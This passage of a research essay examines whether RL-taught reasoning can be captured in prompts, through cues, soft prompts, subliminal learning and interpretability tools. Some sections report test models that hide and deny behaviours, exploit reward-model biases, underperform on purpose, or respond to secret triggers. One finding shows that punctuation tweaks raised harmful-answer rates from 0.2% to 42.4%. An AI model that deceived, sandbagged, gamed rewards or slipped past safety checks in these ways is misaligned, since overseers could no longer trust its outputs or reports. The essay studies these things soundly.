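With the original data, "Chicken" led the model to ignore an algebra problem and make up one about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The low scores are due to the short training. When the researchers renamed the word throughout the full mid-training data, "Chicken" reached 76.9% and "Okay" 75.1%.

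The researchers also tested "Think step by step", a common way to ask a model to reason, by replacing "step by step" in the training data with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. Accuracy rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt, compared with 14.9% for "Think step by step" in the same model. Some apparent instructions may therefore work mainly as cues rather than through their meaning, so a readable prompt may be misleading about why it works.

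The experiments show that a word can work without a relevant meaning, but they don't rule out that meaning sometimes contributes. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 traces, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay" with the original data. "Okay" already helped before mid-training, and it kept its effect after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data. The model had probably learned from ordinary writing that people who write "hmm" or "okay, so" are about to think something through, which is close to learning what the words are for.

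The traces also make it harder to say where the ability came from. Some of the traces came from QwQ and Gemini, which had learned to reason partly through RL, so the cue may elicit habits that Olmo learned by imitating models trained with RL. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that a cue works only if the model has already learned suitable habits in pretraining.

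### Is a cue a written record of what RL taught?

"Okay" is a very short text that helps even on problems that weren't used to choose it. That is enough for a developer who wants higher scores, but we learn almost nothing from it about what RL taught the model.

People can describe the behaviour that follows the cue. After "Okay", 97% of Olmo's answers contained a phrase about checking the work, compared with 5% after "To", another common opening. It should therefore be possible to write an instruction that asks for this behaviour, and the researchers used the prompt optimiser GEPA to try to produce one. Unlike the search for cues, GEPA had access to the correct answers.

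For Olmo, GEPA produced the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully." This raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 67.0%, recovering 76% of RL's gain, but on AIME 2024 accuracy was slightly lower than with no cue. For Qwen3-14B, GEPA's opening began with "Alright" and continued with about 60 tokens of advice about principles, calculations and checking. It reached 79.3%, recovering about half of RL's gain, while "Alright" and a comma alone reached 86.6%, so the added advice seems to have lowered accuracy. These figures are only a rough guide to how much an intelligible instruction can recover, because GEPA ran only once per model and its opening for Olmo starts with a blank line, which may have acted as a cue.

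Cues are also harder to inspect than instructions. In a safety test, Olmo gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests when its answer began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". When the researchers kept the word but changed the punctuation and spacing around it, the rate was 42.4%. A person checking a prompt would have no reason to treat the two openings differently.

### Does RL add abilities or select them?

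Wang and colleagues' results support one side of an existing dispute. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, but does not add new kinds of reasoning. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

An invented example shows why this measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a starting model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. On a single attempt, the starting model averages 6% and the RL-trained model 45%. With 128 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.98^128), so it averages 96%, while the RL-trained model averages 50% because it still never solves B.

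Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models could solve. The starting model had answered 25 of these correctly, and it had at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

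However, a model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. Making good reasoning reliable is a large part of what people mean by skill. Yue and colleagues' finding concerns the range of problems a model can solve at all, rather than how reliably it solves them.

The evidence is mixed on whether RL can take a model beyond what it could do before. *Reasoning or Memorization* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. With correct rewards, the model surpassed the best result the starting model had reached in 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can extend a model's abilities. The released Olmo model solved 68.6% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while its starting model solved 51.9% without the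 cue and 56.6% with it. The starting model might catch up with more attempts, and the test has only 30 problems.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They used RL to teach models to produce a particular film quotation. With a pass/fail reward, a model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did, because it hardly ever received a reward. When the reward gave partial credit for getting closer, RL could teach the quotation even to models that had almost no chance of producing it at first. Whether RL adds a new behaviour or selects an existing one therefore depends partly on the reward.

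This dispute is separate from the question of what people can write down. For example, the film quotation was new to some of these models, but a prompt could include it. AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts were already in its network, but nobody could state them.

### Improvement from random rewards

The most surprising evidence for selection comes from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but rewarded answers at random, regardless of correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

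Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's safeguard against raising a token's probability by more than about a fifth in one round. Random rewards should otherwise raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, and so teach nothing. A token with a probability of 0.85 never reaches the limit, because a fifth more would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. A rare token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024, and beyond that point only the rewards that lower its probability have an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

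One such habit in this model was to write Python code and predict its output without being able to run it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Before training, 61% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without.

If RL had mainly made this habit more common, a prompt should have a similar effect. The researchers forced each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is about half of the gain from RL with correct rewards. A person can understand this instruction, but it works only for models that already reason well in code. It lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

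The same researchers report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over its default prompt.

### Objections to the random-reward result

The gain may have come partly from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. On the newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025), only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Shao and colleagues found that the gains from random and incorrect rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a test written after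 the models' training data was collected.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) states that its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers the objection for the training problems but not for MATH-500, where the contamination showed up. *Checking the Checkers* treats the matter as open and lists memory, GRPO's safeguard, and the strength of the starting model as possible explanations.

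Clay and colleagues add that random rewards can help when all the training questions are about mathematics and the model already tends to answer them correctly. With a wide range of questions, the same rewards make the model's output more random and its performance worse.

With correct rewards, but not with random ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code, then gradually less as its reasoning in plain language improved. RL still helped when the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python. An opening sentence about Python therefore captures only part of what RL taught this model.

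### Longer RL and harder tasks

Wang and colleagues studied RL applied directly to pretrained models, and they warn that longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that no cue can elicit. Their results suggest this. The pretrained model solves 77.9% of MATH-500 with a cue, while Olmo-3-7B-Think, a version with much more training after pretraining, solves 96.5% without one. That training included imitation as well as RL, so RL does not account for the whole 18.6-point gap.

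The cue added nothing to Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already reasons at length by default. A developer who starts from such a model has no easy gain left from a better opening, so further RL has to teach something else. This may include new skills built by combining simpler ones, which two tokens are unlikely to supply. Olmo's result on AIME 2024, where the cue recovered 49% of RL's gain, is probably a better guide to harder tasks than the result on MATH-500.

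### RL with 13 trainable numbers

If RL mostly selects among things a model can already do, it should need to store very little. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little it needs in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's original weights and added an adjustment limited to a few directions chosen in advance. Training set only how far to move along each direction, and many parts of the network shared the same values.

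RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, and to 95% with 120. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the sentence "Check your work carefully." Training the model to imitate correct solutions, again with 13 numbers, raised accuracy to only 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because a model trained by imitation has to store many irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward depends only on what matters for success.

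The GSM8K result may overstate how much reasoning fits into 26 bytes. In a different set-up, the same model scores 88.2% on this test without the additional training, so part of the gain from 76% may come from giving answers in the expected form. Across six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore recovered 66% of the gain from training all the weights, and training 196 recovered 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 numbers recovered only 29%.

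### How much a reward can teach

Morris and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a model can learn from rewards. A pass/fail reward has two possible values, so each rollout supplies at most one bit of information about the task, and less if the result is predictable. If 90% of rollouts pass, each result carries 0.47 bits on average.

In the comparison with GEPA, GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, so the rewards carried at most 24,000 bits, or 3,000 bytes. Ordinary text uses one byte per character, and an English word with its space takes about six characters, so 3,000 bytes is about 500 words. But English is so predictable that a good compression program needs only about one bit per character, so 24,000 bits could encode about 4,000 words. A prompt of one to eight pages could therefore hold all the information in those rewards.

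The limit grows with the length of the run. A million pass/fail rollouts could supply up to 125,000 bytes, or about 20,000 words of ordinary text. A reward with many possible values can also carry more than one bit per rollout.

Large gains may need far fewer bits than the limit allows. Morris and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. That made 90,000 rollouts, but the result was stored in 13 numbers totaling 208 bits. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the score rose by 21.4 points even though the rewards were random and contained no information about mathematics, so the gain came from the model and the training method.

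### Why few bits need not mean few words

Someone with the starting model, the training program, the tasks and the same random numbers could rebuild the RL-trained model from the list of passes and fails. For 24,000 rollouts, the full list fits in a 3,000-byte file. But a person who read it would learn nothing about how to solve the problems, and it wouldn't work as a prompt for the starting model.

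The 13 numbers are also useful only with billions of weights and the directions chosen in advance, and a person can't read a method of reasoning from them. A soft prompt can be just as hard to interpret.

"Okay" is enough for Olmo because it was trained on many worked solutions that start that way. A person who hasn't read those solutions would need a description of what they do after the first word, such as when they check a result and when they abandon an approach. That description could be much longer than two tokens, and nobody has shown that the starting model would follow it as well as it follows "Okay".

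## RL gains captured in learned vectors and the attempt to put them in words

The opening word "Okay" raised the scores of pretrained models but did nothing for a model that already reasoned at length. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors that take the place of words in the input, can do more. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used them to reproduce RL's gains on starting models that had already been fine-tuned. When they described in English what one soft prompt had changed, the description had almost no effect on the model.

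### Fitting an RL run into 256 vectors

Zhang and colleagues collected pairs of public models, one from before an RL run and one from after it. The RL-trained model answered thousands of questions, and in most cases the researchers kept only the answers that passed an automatic check. They then placed 256 vectors at the start of the pre-RL model's system prompt and adjusted only these vectors, so that the model gave the RL-trained model's answers a higher probability. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, except that everything learned goes into the input.

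They repeated this in 23 settings, with models of 7 to 35 billion weights. The soft prompt recovered at least 90% of RL's gain in 22 settings and matched or beat the RL-trained model in 15. These are six of them, with scores in per cent:

| RL-trained model | Test | Starting score | After RL | With soft prompt | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B | Competition mathematics | 76.5 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 96% |
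| Qwen3-Swallow-8B | Competition mathematics | 63.7 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 96% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | Programming problems | 55.7 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 101% |
| MiMo-7B | Programming problems | 50.2 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 88% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Fixing bugs in real software | 24.9 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 108% |
| TMax-27B | Tasks at a command line | 43.5 | 46.1 | 48.7 | 200% |

The DeepSWE result is the most impressive, because fixing a bug takes many dependent steps and RL's gain was large. The 200% for TMax is much weaker evidence, because the test has only 89 tasks with three attempts at each, and RL added just seven successes to the soft prompt's 14. MiMo on programming was the one setting below 90%. Its developers had not published their RL data, so the researchers trained the vectors on other programming questions. In another bug-fixing setting, the prompted model also received the RL-trained model's predictions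 of where the bugs were, so the 92% there is not a fair comparison.

### Scores selected on the test set

A soft prompt's performance rises and falls during training. For many of the 23 settings, Zhang and colleagues saved several versions and reported the one that scored highest on the test itself, so they call these results exploratory. In one GPT-OSS run, the best of 13 versions recovered 92.6% of the gain and the last recovered 85.7%, so the choice of version can add several points.

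A separate experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers took four models trained with RL from the same starting model, each in a different subject, and always used the last version of the soft prompt.

| Subject | Starting score | After RL | With soft prompt | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.9 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 97% |
| Following precise instructions | 42.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 97% |
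| Science | 44.4 | 50.4 | 49.2 | 80% |
| Programming | 58.6 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 73% |

The training settings were chosen using the instruction-following test, so even this table isn't a fully independent check. But it suggests that "at least 90%" is somewhat too high, and that the broader finding still holds that vectors in the input can recover most of RL's gain.

The vectors seem to hold ways of working more than answers. When 31% of the training answers were wrong, the GPT-OSS soft prompt still recovered 90.5% of the gain, compared with 96.1% when all were right. These ways of working also carry over between subjects. Placing all four soft prompts one after another raised the science score to 57.8, well above the score of the model trained on science with RL. Removing the mathematics vectors lowered the combined prompt's science score by 6.5 points.

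None of this makes the learned behaviour easier to put into words. For GPT-OSS, the soft prompt's 256 vectors contain 737,280 trained numbers. A small set of added weights of about the same size recovered 95.7% of the gain from the same answers, so the soft prompt is largely another place to store the results of training. Like the adapters with 13 numbers, the soft prompt shows that RL's changes can be compact. In GPT-OSS, two vectors recovered 51% of the gain and 32 recovered 90%.

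### What the vectors changed

Reading a soft prompt by replacing each vector with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary would mostly give back the randomly chosen words that training started from. In all six models the researchers checked, at least 84% of the vectors had the same nearest word at the end of training as at the start, even though the vectors in five of the models had moved far from those words.

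Zhang and colleagues learned more by measuring how the soft prompt's vectors changed the model's output. They had the RL-trained GPT-OSS answer 100 new mathematics questions twice each. Then they ran the starting model over these answers, with and without the soft prompt, and compared its next-token probabilities with the RL-trained model's at every position. The soft prompt reduced the average KL divergence between the two models by 86.8%, from 0.225 to 0.030.

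The tokens that gained most were the question mark, "But" and "Check". Those that lost most were paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus". The starting model tends to state a result and move on. With the vectors in its input, it more often checks the result before moving on, as the RL-trained model does.

The researchers also tested how the vectors affect the answer. A language model processes each token by *attending* to earlier ones, or mixing in information from them. The vectors could affect the answer indirectly, by changing how the model reads the question, or directly, when the answer's tokens attend to them. The vectors kept 80% of their improvement in KL divergence when only the answer's tokens could attend to them, and 33% when only the tokens before the answer could. So the vectors mostly act while the model is writing. These figures come from one soft prompt and 60 answers, so small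 differences between them would mean little.

### An accurate description with almost no effect

If the soft prompt makes the model check its work, an instruction to check its work might do the same. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vectors with several instructions.

| Input or setting | Share of KL gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| The soft prompt before training | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check every intermediate result | 2.1% |
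| Longer version that adds a second method and unusual cases | 1.6% |
| Instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| Higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The instruction to check did no better than the random vocabulary items that training started from. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they tried only two instructions about checking, both written by hand, and did not search for better ones.

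The instruction to check *every* result may also be wrong. An RL-trained model presumably checks some results and accepts others, and part of its skill may be choosing which to check. An instruction that raises the probability of "Check" after every line would move the model closer to the RL-trained one at some positions and further away at others. A better instruction might specify which results to check. Surgeons tended to leave out the same kind of decision when they explained an operation.

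Judging the instructions by accuracy instead of the KL gap could lead to a different conclusion, but the researchers did not measure their effect on accuracy. GEPA's plain suggestion to analyse the problem carefully recovered much of RL's gain for Olmo on one test. An instruction to check might likewise raise GPT-OSS's score by several points, even though it closes only 2.1% of the KL gap.

The test also left little room for the instructions to make a difference. At each position, the model was reading an answer written by the RL-trained model, including its checks. A model that has just read several checks is likely to continue in that style anyway. If the starting model wrote its own answer, the instruction could affect whether it began checking. The soft prompt also closed 86.5% of the gap on the starting model's own answers, but the researchers report no such figure for the instructions.

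An instruction found by search would probably do considerably better on accuracy. But to have even half the soft prompt's effect on the KL gap, it would need about 20 times the effect of the instruction to check, which seems unlikely for a few sentences of ordinary advice.

### What a prompt can do inside a transformer

Theory places some limits on any prompt, whether it consists of words or vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens and the token itself, then outputs the weighted average of the information they carry. A prompt adds more items to that average. If the prompt receives a share α of the weight, then in the first layer

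new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × average over the prompt

Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its attention to one number in the question and 20% to another. If a prompt receives half of the attention, the two numbers keep 30% and 10%. The first still gets three times as much as the second, and no prompt can change that ratio in this layer, although changing the model's weights can.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). They concluded that prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. In one experiment, a small transformer had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Adding trained vectors to its input could not make it sort in descending order, but training its weights could.

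The limit is weaker in a deep network. The prompt changes the first layer's output for each token, so later layers receive different information and may divide their attention differently. In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers showed that some transformers can approximate any continuous function if they receive a suitable series of vectors. But they chose the weights of those transformers for the purpose, and the series may have to be extremely long, so the result doesn't establish how much a prompt can do for a particular language model. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more informative here, because they show that most of these RL gains could be achieved without changing the weights.

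One of their tests also shows that the soft prompt does more than push every token in the same direction. When they replaced what each answer token took from the vectors in the fifth layer with the average over all answer tokens, the share of the improvement that remained fell from 80% to 28%. Much of the effect evidently depends on different tokens taking different information from the vectors, as one would expect of a habit that varies with the situation.

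The attention formula applies to the vectors and the instructions in the same way, so it can't explain why only the vectors succeeded. The two differ in how many choices they offer. A 256-token text drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens can hold about 4,500 bits of information, whereas each of the 737,280 numbers in the soft prompt can vary almost continuously. A text with the same effect as the vectors may not exist, or may be very hard to find.

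### Subliminal learning: a preference hidden in numbers

Researchers can test a search for such a text on a case where they know the answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. A researcher gives a model a system prompt that tells it to love cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes another copy of the model, without the system prompt, on these answers, which contain only numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the new copy names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

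This is called *subliminal learning*, because the data pass on a trait that nobody can see in them. It happens most consistently when both copies come from the same model, so the numbers seem to carry the preference through that model's associations rather than through a code any reader could learn.

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the hidden instruction from the numbers alone. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

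1. It trains 128 vectors in place of the system prompt, with the model's weights fixed, until the model gives the number lists a high probability.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model has only the vectors to go on, but it answers in words.
3. It builds up the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, tests all 64 results as real system prompts on 256 examples, and keeps the best four. At the end, it returns the best draft from any round.

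The third step is necessary because the model often answers with something generic, such as a statement that it is a helpful assistant.

The researchers ran SALVE and other methods five times for each of four animals. The loss in the table measures how improbable the number lists are under each prompt. Differences in loss estimate differences in KL divergence, so they show how much of the KL gap each prompt closed.

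| System prompt | Loss | Share of KL gap closed | Runs that named the animal | Model gives that animal as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0% | – | 4% |
| The original instruction | 0.410 | 100% | – | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Found by LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model describe trained vectors | 0.445 | 69% | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| Found by GBDA, which searches for tokens directly | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 | 9% |
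| Found by OPRO, in which a language model proposes prompts | 0.551 | −25% | 0 of 20 | 9% |

One SALVE prompt for the cat data describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GBDA produced gibberish that closed 63% of the gap but barely changed the model's favourite animal, so a prompt can fit the training data well without passing on the trait.

OPRO, which works much like GEPA, produced sensible advice about number puzzles and missed the animal in all 20 runs, although a short, effective text existed. Such a text may also have existed where GEPA failed to match RL in the earlier comparisons. But the number lists are an extreme case. In a test where the answers openly reflected the hidden instruction, several of the ordinary methods could find related prompts.

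### Why a sentence is easier to recover than an RL run

Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the original instruction fits the answers at least as well as any other prompt. For any candidate prompt, the loss is

loss = constant + KL divergence from the model with the original prompt to the model with the candidate

The search's target is the original prompt, which brings the divergence to its minimum of zero. Under mild conditions, no other prompt does this, because two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same probabilities.

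With an RL-trained model, there may be no prompt that reduces the divergence to zero, because the model's answers come from different weights. A search would still find some text with the lowest loss, but that text could leave most of the gap open, as the instructions to check did in GPT-OSS.

The hidden preference is also a single theme that affects every answer and that the model can name. SALVE sometimes worked even when the trait had not come from a prompt. In one experiment, the researchers instilled the trait by adding a vector to the first model's activations, and SALVE could still describe it. For SALVE to work, it may therefore matter more that the trait is single and nameable than that it came from a prompt. Hu and colleagues expect one prompt to capture only the most noticeable effects of a dataset, and RL may teach many small habits at once.

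They came closer to ordinary training with preference data. From 740,000 pairs of answers, they selected the 25,000 whose preferred answer became most favoured when a model received a prompt about being sycophantic or one about being evil. The selected pairs look unrelated to these prompts, yet training on them produces the behaviour. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs found a prompt that let a language model acting as an auditor identify the trait. Some prompts were odd, such as one that told the model to give only compliments and then warned that it was very judgemental about carbohydrates. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always produced generic prompts.

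SALVE can search for a prompt that fits any set of answers, including those of the RL-trained GPT-OSS. Neither team reports trying this, but the result would be directly comparable with the 86.8% for the soft prompt and the 2.1% for the instruction to check.

### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Other methods start from the changed weights. *Diff Interpretation Tuning* fine-tunes thousands of copies of a model, each on a known topic. It then trains a single adapter that makes every copy name its topic when asked. Finally, it attaches the adapter to new copies trained on topics the adapter has not seen.

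Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained one adapter on copies that brought up a hidden topic after a secret code. They trained another on copies that had learned stories based on a single news headline. A language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter | Naming the hidden topic | Giving the headline |
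|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on its own kind of fine-tuning and almost completely failed on the other. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code that activated the topic, but these found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models tested. The researchers think it may be harder to work backwards from a behaviour to its trigger than to trigger the behaviour and report it. For an RL-trained model, the equivalent would be finding out that it checks its work but not when it does so.

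In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours, and their adapter carried over better to new kinds of fine-tuning. They tested it on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had learned to deny them. An investigating agent made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

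They also tried the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never stated their shared aim, which was to get high scores from reward models. The adapter also produces many false reports, often of behaviours from its own training data. With it, two models that underperformed on purpose reported doing so in 33.0% of responses, but comparable models that did not underperform on purpose also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

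A description can be correct and still be useless as a prompt. "It questions its intermediate results" would probably be rated highly as a description of what RL taught GPT-OSS, but the same idea written as an instruction closed only 2.1% of the KL gap. Hu and colleagues used a harder test than rating descriptions, putting SALVE's prompts back into the model and measuring its behavior.

### Turning activations into text

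Researchers can also try to put a model's activations into words. Minder and colleagues ran models on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning and compared their activations on the first few tokens. An agent that used these differences identified the general aim of fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. But all 33 had been fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. The researchers found little or no readable trace of the broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the signal.

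A *natural language autoencoder* translates activations directly into prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. RL rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close, so it learns to include the information needed for reconstruction. The trained pairs preserved 60–80% of the variation among activations.

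In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated but the answers had not. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched the causes of the model's output. While the model was writing a rhyme that would end in "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, converted it back into activations and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

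The descriptions also contain invented details, so a passage about a dynasty may produce a description that names a king the passage never mentions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with longer training, descriptions became better at predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims but also found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of auditing.

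Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to the difference between a model and a fine-tuned copy that hid a secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions named the word 9.2% of the time. After the researchers trained the autoencoder further on such differences, the rate rose to 35.8% on words not used in that training. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

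None of these success rates comes from a model that had learned the behaviour through RL. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used GRPO to train the autoencoder, not the models it described. The closest case is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on Claude Mythos Preview, where descriptions of activations from training transcripts showed reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. Each description covers a single moment in one transcript. To find out what a model had learned from an RL run, researchers would have to compare many such moments from before and after the run, then test whether the resulting text changed the starting model's behaviour.

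## Worked solutions as teachers, and skills that needed practice

Zhang and colleagues could not put their soft prompts into words, but they had trained those vectors on ordinary text, the RL-trained models' answers. Those answers evidently contain enough to recover most of RL's gain. A worked solution shows each decision where it comes up, which an instruction rarely does. "Check your results" doesn't specify which results to check, but a hundred solutions show the choices made in each case. The writer doesn't have to know which choices matter, just as visitors to a laser laboratory could copy a short lead without knowing why it was short.

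### Learning from R1's solutions

The best-known test of this comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it describes R1, a model with 671 billion weights that learned to reason largely through RL. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller models to imitate them. One of these was Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek also took the same pretrained model and applied RL to it directly, for more than 10,000 steps. These are the percentages each version got right:

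| Test | RL directly | Imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation produced better scores on every test, but R1 had started from a model about 20 times the size of the one that imitated it. The smaller model therefore learned from the results of a much larger model's RL, which it might never have reached through its own. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that further progress might still need stronger pretrained models and more RL.

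The student model also learned through changes to its weights. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of competition problems from 2024, so a thousand solutions of that length would come to almost nine million tokens. That is far longer than the page or two a prompt optimiser usually writes.

### A thousand examples

But a thousand solutions is very little training data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped made it reason for longer and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

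*LIMO* (2025) accounts for results like this by proposing that a few carefully chosen demonstrations may be enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge a subject requires. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise takes the success of 1,000 examples as a sign that the ability was already latent in the pretrained weights.

But models trained with RL had written the examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the original set came from Gemini, and a later version, s1.1, replaced those solutions with R1's. A thousand examples may be enough to pass on a way of reasoning, but that doesn't mean anyone could have written them without RL.

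### Which solutions teach

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed the size difference between teacher and pupil. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct solutions either from the model itself or from a version of it trained with RL on 7,500 mathematics problems. To collect the original model's solutions, they sampled 256 attempts at each problem and kept up to eight correct ones.

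| Training | Correct on training problems | Correct on new problems | Share of gain recovered on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% | 7% |
| Imitating the RL-trained model's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% | 95% |
| RL | 80.9% | 74.8% | 100% |

Both sets of solutions were correct, so the second set must have contained something more than right answers. Kim and colleagues looked for it, but the RL-trained model's solutions were not noticeably longer, and they contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The text of the solutions carried nearly all of RL's gain, but the researchers could not identify which part of it was responsible.

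Some of what the worked solutions taught may not be visible to any reader. In the experiments on subliminal learning, a model passed on its preference for cats through lists of numbers, mainly to copies of itself. Kim and colleagues' teacher and pupil also began as the same model. Training an unrelated model on both sets of solutions would show how much of the advantage depends on that shared starting point.

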